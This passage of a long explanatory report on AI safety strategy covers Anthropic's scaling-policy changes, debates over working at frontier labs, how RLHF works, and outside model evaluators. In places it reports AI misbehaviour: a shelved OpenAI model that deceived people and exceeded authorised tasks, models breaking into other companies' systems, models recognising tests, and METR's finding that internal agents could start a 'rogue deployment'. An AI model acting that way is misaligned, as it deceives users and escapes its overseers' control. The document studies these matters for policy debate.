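The commitment was never as firm as many people believed. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct readers who still took the promise as binding.

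Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the development of version 3. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments he argued for removing.

Part of Anthropic's explanation was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A company that isn't sure how risky its own models are will have trouble persuading its rivals or a government to act.

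It also had doubts about pausing alone. If a careful developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, those others set the pace and the careful developer can no longer do safety research. This argument relies on weakest-link risk, so it is a good one where any developer could cause the harm. It is less convincing where the danger lies in being first, because a pause by the leader then stops the most dangerous project for as long as the pause lasts.

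Williams and Freund consider two other things Anthropic could have done. It could have honoured the promise and fallen behind, or kept it until the time came and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly, explain why and publish regular reports on its risks. They had first reacted badly to the change, and they still fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. If other companies copy the policies Anthropic adopts, they may also copy its decision to drop one.

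Anthropic's remaining promise is to use up its lead over other developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic says was still current on 2 December, contains commitments that depend on the company's competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
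| All competitors with such models can make that strong case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. For example, if developers would normally increase the effective scale of their models 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would mean increasing it 81-fold in the same year.

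The promise to delay unilaterally resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm pauses until its rival catches up. But the commitments don't cover a close race against at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worries Anthropic's critics. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its managers at the time would decide.

### Calvin's nine criticisms

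Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, publicly raised much of this record with Anthropic. On 19 October 2026 he wrote that the company's response to the leaked bill had still not addressed the central issue, and he listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company it was. Amodei replied two days later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange and summarizes the answers.

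| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on faster AI research | These are ordinary business, and came before his call to slow down |
| Version 3 of the scaling policy, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The company needed flexibility |
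| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration, the comment about second place, and the draft bill | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei answered with his own list of nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. They included the work on SB 53, the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay, the Pentagon dispute, support for limits on chip exports, the refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. He also said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, and that this strategy works much better for a company at the frontier.

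This last point is the most candid in the exchange, and a large concession. If the theory requires Anthropic to be at the frontier, then chips, enormous computing deals and automated research are part of the strategy. Calling them ordinary business doesn't answer the charge that they speed up the field. They came before the call to slow down, but that answers only a charge of hypocrisy.

The two lists are also hard to compare. The Mythos delay gave up part of a lead measured in months. Computing deals worth $500 billion will add to capabilities for years, though rivals might have bought some of the same chips. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions were expensive, but thinks the company had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, some not obvious to the public. To that extent, they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a free choice. He concludes that a company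 can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

### Believing that you are the safer developer

Zarkesh's letter, published on 26 November, may explain how a company of sincere people could arrive at Calvin's list. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier for them to justify giving up a safety principle to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would accept a risk of falling behind.

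Zarkesh also argues that because Anthropic justifies its speed by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, it has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, above all Altman and OpenAI. If they turned out to share its worries, its acceleration would be harder to defend. Zarkesh thinks individuals have a similar motive to believe their work is justified, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that it may do harm. Anthropic's incentive could also lead it to reject a fair agreement to slow down, since people can always find a reasonable objection to an agreement, and nobody inside the company could easily separate that objection from the company's interests.

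Ben Thompson, who writes about the strategy of technology companies, similarly argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals, even though that is a convenient thing for it to believe, and the Mythos delay is some evidence that it is. Zarkesh gives the company "a great deal of credit" for costly decisions of this kind, including its work with embedded evaluators and the delay of its next large training run. The argument shows that Anthropic's assessment of its rivals deserves less weight than an outsider's, but not that the assessment is wrong. The same argument applies to OpenAI, whose founders started the company because they distrusted Google.

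Anthropic tries to guard against this kind of drift by stating conditions under which it would change course. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But its own managers would have to reach that conclusion, and Zarkesh's argument gives a reason to expect them to reach it late.

### The duty to change the circumstances

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's research institute, writing as So8res (2026), accepts for the sake of argument that somebody might be right to build dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. He isn't confident what the right choice is in such a situation. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on an even greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*" that force the choice.

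By this standard, racing more carefully than OpenAI isn't enough. If Anthropic's leaders believe that competition is pushing everyone towards a disaster, they should tell the public and governments so as clearly as they can. Soares thinks they don't. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei talked instead about what a recently resigned employee had or hadn't said about Anthropic. According to Soares, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

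In Amodei's defence, he has supported state laws, and during the autumn of 2026 he called publicly for slower development, which few chief executives do while their company is in the lead. A company that told the public it might kill everyone could also lose the staff and customers on whom its influence depends. But that argument is the kind Zarkesh warns about, because it treats keeping the company's position as a reason to say less about the danger. Almost no company could meet Soares's standard, so it is most useful for judging particular choices, such as whether the draft bill asked for as much as Anthropic's leaders believed was necessary.

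### How much lead there would be to burn

On 29 November, an author writing as CA23 published an essay on the forum LessWrong that tried to infer Anthropic's real plan from its behaviour. According to CA23, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. It will then let AI systems improve themselves the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that makes the world permanently safer, such as preventing anyone from building dangerous AI. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, although its scaling policy does include delaying while it has a lead.

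CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, begins with the case for Anthropic's strategy. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few people have a complete plan for it. If the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals were negligible, the strategy might even be the best available. Commercial success also helps with policy, Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways, and the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices. CA23 also offers a stranger defence, that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to want more power.

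The main practical objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to give up. The public rankings are consistent with this. Amodei says Anthropic had a several-month lead with its Mythos models, which suggests that private leads can be longer than public ones, but they don't seem to last. Anthropic can also only guess what OpenAI or Google has in private, so it may never get the "clear evidence" its policy requires, even when it is ahead.

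The value of a short pause depends on how hard the problem is. If AI systems tripled the speed of safety research, researchers could do three months of today's work in one month. That might be enough to repair a known fault in a model's training, but it is very little if they first have to discover what the fault is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so only an international agreement is likely to provide the time. Amodei expects that the right choices can make the risk very small. A lead of a few months matters most if the problem's difficulty is somewhere between what these two views imply, because the lead is far too short if Lifland is right and Anthropic hardly needs it if the problem is easy.

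The Mythos delay is the closest thing to a test of the idea. Anthropic used part of its lead to work on safeguards, then released the models. The product was finished, the work needed to protect the public from its misuse was clear, and customers were waiting. Pausing before recursive self-improvement would instead mean giving up the next model when it would be worth most, with no obvious date for starting again.

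### After the stock market listing

The financial writer Byrne Hobart admits in *Understanding Anthropic* (2026) that he was slow to take the company seriously as a business, because it looked like a more cautious, less commercial version of OpenAI. But on 19 November 2026, investors bought about $81 billion of its shares in the largest public offering on record, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

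At that value, a 5% fall in the share price reduces the company's worth by about $88 billion, more than the whole offering raised. A private company that delays a model has to explain the delay to a few large investors, some of whom may have bought shares because they worry about AI. When a listed company delays one, investors reprice its shares within minutes, and its staff see the effect on their own savings. Staff with a stake in their company's success were among the people who brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

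The listing has some advantages for safety. A company with $81 billion in new money depends less on any single investor or cloud provider, and can better afford a few months of lower sales. A listed company is also liable under securities law if it misleads shareholders, so its statements about the risks of its products may become more careful. The 5% of its stock that Anthropic gave to a public benefit fund could pay for a lot of work outside the company, although the fund, like Tallinn, will have more to give if Anthropic keeps growing.

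Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interest against profit and could lawfully approve a pause that shareholders disliked. The law doesn't require them to do this, and only shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission. Under the scaling policy, the trust receives regular briefings on risk and can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trust can't use the policy to stop the directors from weakening the promise to delay.

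## Taking safety jobs inside the leading developers

In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Employees who worry about catastrophe could in principle use the same power to make a developer more careful, and many have joined the leading companies hoping to influence them from inside.

Most of these people take safety jobs. They do alignment research, test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft or write policy.

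### Reasons to join

An outside researcher can study only the models a developer makes available. An employee can examine them months earlier, inspect their weights, and run experiments that need more chips than a university could afford. If the developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, its staff may be the only people who can see that model misbehave.

Employees can also persuade their colleagues, but at Anthropic, at least, ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A new recruit who argues that AI is dangerous may be telling a manager something they already believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Marks said companies keep building because of commercial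 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

An employee who learns that the company is hiding a dangerous test result can report it to the board, a regulator or the press. This requires someone inside the company, but a junior researcher is badly placed to do it because companies tend to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. A known whistleblower can expect to lose access to that information. The danger may also build up gradually, without any single event that outsiders would accept as proof.

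The most common argument for joining is that somebody else will take the job otherwise. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, points out that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If a worried applicant turns down an alignment job, it will go to someone equally skilled who doesn't care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), and the refusal won't slow the company down.

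This argument assumes that applicants are interchangeable in skill but not in values. If so, the worried applicant's skill adds nothing either, and the benefit of joining comes entirely from what their values lead them to do differently. They might choose research that could still work on much more capable models, object to a bad decision, or resign at the right moment. Tallinn's concession about investors applies here too. One applicant is easy to replace, but if everyone who worries about AI refused these jobs, developers might struggle to find people who understand the subject.

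### What the employer controls

A cautious employee's freedom to do things differently depends on the employer, which decides which projects get chips, which results the team may publish, and whether a bad test result delays a release. Competition pushes managers to favour research that improves the next model over research that might matter in five years. Confidentiality agreements can also stop researchers from taking useful methods elsewhere.

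Non-disparagement agreements can keep people quiet even after they leave a developer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, which reached far more people than an internal memo would have.

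Good safety research can also serve as safety-washing, even if the researchers are sincere. Lawmakers who see a large safety team may infer that the company has the problem under control, although the team may think otherwise. Every expert who joins a developer also means one fewer at a university or government agency who could check the company's claims without depending on it for a salary.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

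80,000 Hours used to view these jobs more favorably. An earlier version of its review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, called them "an important career option" and among the best ways to gain skills and contacts in AI. It listed as an advantage the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security, but it also warned of substantial harm in some cases and advised against certain roles.

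Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that 80,000 Hours revised the review in May 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more worried about working for these companies. It still thought that whether to take a job depended on the role and the company, but it now put more emphasis on harm. Koehler and colleagues thought the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including jobs outside research and engineering. But 80,000 Hours still recommended some roles in safety, governance and security, because so much of the important work happens inside the companies.

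In March 2026 the review still described the industry as it stood in summer 2024, so its advice predates the resignations of 2026 and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Its distinction between roles still holds, but it doesn't settle the difficult case of alignment researchers, who may speed up development by succeeding at the job 80,000 Hours recommends.

### How human ratings train a model

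The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped invent and OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a lot, but not to be helpful. If a user asks how to bake bread, it may respond with more questions about bread, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF changes this in four steps.

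1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them from best to worst.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

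In the third step, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the reward model's prediction is

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then stand in for human raters and score millions of answers that nobody has read.

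The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that only chased high scores would learn to exploit them, for example by producing strange text that happens to score well. The fourth step therefore includes a penalty. The algorithm maximises

score − β × log(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer scores 2 and has become 20 times as likely, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the answer counts as 1.7. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary text, but doesn't solve the deeper problem that raters reward answers that look right to them, including some that are wrong.

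### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Alignment researchers wanted such a method because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining the movement in code. They used about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Over the next three years, OpenAI's safety researchers used the method to make language models better at tasks such as summarising text.

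In early 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, training on feedback took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and said the training methods were the same, apart from slight differences in data collection.

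Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, estimated the net effect two months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He still thought the early work had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers needed a basic solution before they could make progress on harder problems, such as training models on tasks that people can't judge, and that many proposals for those problems use the same components.

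Christiano thought the acceleration from RLHF was small. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, so he believed RLHF had not yet added much to companies' income, and that companies would have developed it anyway by the time it did. He also argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. His overhang argument was that if models had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have come more suddenly once somebody noticed. He did not think that every improvement to RLHF counted as progress in alignment.

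Critics replied that ChatGPT's effect on investment mattered far more than OpenAI's income at the time. A model that had interested mainly programmers became a product that anyone could use, and Google, Microsoft and many investors then spent far more on AI. On this view, the number of safety researchers is a poor measure of how much they sped up AI development, because one of their few results, RLHF, made models pleasant to talk to. Some critics add that RLHF hides a model's faults without removing them, so people trust the model sooner than they should.

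Christiano is probably right that a successful chatbot was coming anyway. By late 2022 DeepMind and Anthropic had both built assistants of the same kind. But they had used the same method, and several of the people involved came from the same small group of researchers. Without only OpenAI's 2022 work, a product like ChatGPT might have arrived a few months later. The delay might have been longer without any of the work alignment researchers had done on human feedback since 2017, unless training by imitation alone had produced a chatbot good enough to attract the public.

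The defender of Open Philanthropy's grant estimated that effective altruists at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. That estimate covers all their work there, not only RLHF. RLHF alone may have brought it forward by some months, which would fit both the estimate and the record of the other companies, but nobody has measured its effect.

The benefit is just as hard to measure. RLHF gave researchers a basis for later methods, as Christiano hoped. But according to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and isn't clearly on track to get one. If the harder problems remain unsolved when such systems arrive, the benefit will not have been worth the months given up for it.

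### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on these harder problems. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which was an unusually specific promise and a success for the staff who had argued for it.

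OpenAI promised to set aside a fifth of the chips it had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it would own later, so the promise was less generous than it sounded. If its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

People familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that it did not get even that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

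Like Google's promise of an ethics board for DeepMind, the 20% pledge depended entirely on the company keeping its word. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many chips the team received, and the team's leaders could do little except leave. When they left, they took their knowledge to other developers. Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, while Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which added another company to those trying to build advanced AI.

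### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Two years later, safety tests led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, one of its main products, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

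This is the clearest known case of safety testing changing a release at OpenAI, but the testers may not deserve all the credit. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Earlier in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require it to disclose its risks to investors. Any management in that position might have been cautious. Still, somebody had to run the tests and set in advance a standard that the model could fail.

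The delay to customers was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Development may not have slowed at all, since OpenAI had already begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan.

The episode also bears on the argument about RLHF. If a developer won't release a model until it passes alignment tests, any technique that helps it pass brings the release forward. Halberstadt describes this as the critics' main objection to alignment work on current models. They also think that these techniques won't work on superintelligence and that they make a small accident less likely to frighten people into a pause. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits the objection about speed, since the company waited for stronger safeguards before releasing those models generally. It would presumably have released them earlier if it had had better safeguards sooner.

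Safety jobs can thus delay a release, when a tester finds a fault, or speed it up, when a researcher repairs one. A repair that works is still worth having, because in Gan's model the risk that developers add by speeding up cancels at most about a third of the benefit. That doesn't apply to a repair that only helps the model pass the test. Current models "know when they're being tested", as a departing Anthropic researcher said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a good result may show only that a model behaves well during tests. Research that makes tests harder to fool is therefore among the more valuable work a safety employee can do, even though it is likely to delay products.

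### The resignations of 2026

That researcher was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on how to train models, so this was not a safety job. In a public post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to the post, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

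Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely. Coxon told Axios that they had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. They feared that pressure to race would eventually lead the company to skip steps in its oversight. Coxon also thought paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic around the same time, made a similar argument in more detail.

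The post had more than 115 million views within days. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference to timing. By September, a run of striking AI results and an OpenAI model's break-in at the company Hugging Face had made the public ready to listen. The next resignation may therefore have much less effect.

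Coxon's warning was also more credible because people still at Anthropic backed it. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Marks published a similar thread in a personal capacity. Ishual and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* had already called on employees to speak out in this way if they joined a developer to make AI safer but would prefer a ban to the present race. Speaking out while staying is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the employee keeps their access. But it also lets the employer point out that its own worried experts have chosen to stay.

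Most departures have no such effect, because people who leave over a lack of caution rarely criticise their former employer in public. Many simply find the work unpleasant and think they can do better research elsewhere. Halberstadt advises recruits to announce before they start what would make them leave, and to coordinate any resignation with colleagues. These limits vary widely from person to person. A blogger called Agatha recounts, for instance, that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT.

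### Alexander's case against stopping alone

By October, many people who worried about AI were urging employees to follow Coxon. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against them in his essay *Against SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that careful companies must stop building advanced AI even if others carry on, that worried employees should quit whatever their role, and that countries should restrict AI even if their rivals don't.

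Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Plan C needs developers whose staff understand alignment and care about it. If those people quit, or if the careful companies stop, careless companies will build the most powerful systems.

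Since at least 2022, people have made the similar argument that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that could be shamed, which were also the ones with serious safety teams. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, agrees with Alexander. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up, and no company would then have a lead that gave it time to be cautious. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

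According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for someone who accepts some combination of four claims: alignment will almost certainly fail under Plan C, racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause.

Coxon's post is good evidence that a resignation can raise awareness, but not yet that awareness leads to a pause. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He also agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but it doesn't follow that each person has to work on both. Some can quit and campaign while others stay. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

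The case for staying at a careful company depends heavily on how much safer it really is than its rivals, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, while its careless rival would do so 40% of the time. The overall risk is 28%. If many staff quit and the careful company's chance of being first falls to 55%, the risk rises to 29%. Suppose also that a global pause would cut the risk to 8%. The resignations then lower the overall risk if they make a pause more than about 5 percentage points more likely. If the careful company would cause a catastrophe 35% of the time, an increase of less than 1 point is enough.

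### Replies from Buterin and Pace

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that anyone should rely on such a judgement. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he describes Plan C as a plan for careful companies to race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it at the last possible moment. He thinks this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, because both rest on the claim that we are the good side and must therefore get there first.

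Buterin takes his test from Alexander's earlier writing, which praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate is one such method, but violence isn't. Racing fails the test because a careless company can race just as well as a careful one, and can believe just as sincerely that it is careful. The history of the field supports Buterin. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and each new company added a competitor.

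Alexander replied that he had repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. But when bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should "unilaterally surrender". He opposes war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he wants a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels prepare to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

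Alexander's comparisons involve harm that comes from the wrong side winning, while Pace's involve an attempt that is dangerous whoever makes it. Pace's fit AI if nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, and Alexander's fit if a careful developer with a few months' lead probably could. Alexander's also suit researchers who test models better than those who make models more capable, because the second group adds directly to the danger Pace describes. Testers mostly don't, so it is odd for SURA to ask the same of both.

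### Stopping on conditions

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one developer announces that it has stopped capability research and moves those researchers to alignment and product work. If others don't pause in response, the developer resumes training. It keeps its staff and income, and loses only the time it spends finding out whether anyone will follow.

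Irving does not think it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. A pause that a company defines in terms of its own teams and projects is simpler to start.

Employees could attach conditions too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months that takes effect only once a minimum number of employees at every frontier developer in the world have signed. Signatories could then take leave, strike, or come to work and do only safety research. Because nobody has to stop until staff at the less careful companies have also committed, the pledge answers Alexander's main objection to quitting.

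A single developer whose staff won't sign can also block the whole pledge. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees at several developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, so support is fairly wide, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Researchers who build new models would have to join a strike in large numbers, because a developer can keep training without its safety staff for some time. A strike would also disrupt less as models take over more of the research, and it would stop very little once they can do the researchers' whole job.

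## Outside evaluators with access to the leading developers

Safety staff can examine a developer's unreleased models, but the developer pays and can dismiss them. Outside evaluators test models, interview employees and read internal records without funding the developer or joining its staff. They report what they find to the company, a government or the public. Their influence depends on who grants them access, what they are allowed to see and who controls what they publish.

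### Who evaluates whom

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and became independent in 2023. It works with the companies that have the strongest models, and has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

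The British and US governments do similar work. Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, focuses on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

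All three choose developers mainly by capability, but the developers then decide whether to take part. These are the main formal agreements.

| Date | Evaluator | Developer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | CAISI, under an earlier name | OpenAI, Anthropic | Testing and research |
| February 2025 | British government | Anthropic | Broad memorandum that includes work with the UK institute |
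| July 2025 | British government | OpenAI | The same |
| December 2025 | UK institute | Google DeepMind | Safety and security research |
| February 2026 | METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | One-off pilot on risks from AI used inside the companies |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before and after release |
| 18 September 2026 | Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation |
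| 15 October 2026 | METR | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation |

Meta has no agreement with either government on this list, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has one only with CAISI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have none. Anyone can test their open-weight models without permission, but only after release, when a bad result can no longer stop people from downloading the weights.

### Terms of access

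Evaluators often get versions of a model that customers can't use. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides what the model could have done. CAISI can run tests in classified settings, so officials may learn a lot that the public doesn't. Its priorities also follow the government's. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

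METR publishes more. For its pilot in early 2026, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down.

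The companies had no right to approve that report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the pilot at any point, for any reason, without METR disclosing it. Readers who see four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad.

METR's terms at Anthropic have varied between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document.

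| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, the company's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
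| Study of AI-assisted research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact it, though METR could say so |
| Embedded evaluation, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | No veto, but can redact certain kinds of information |

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

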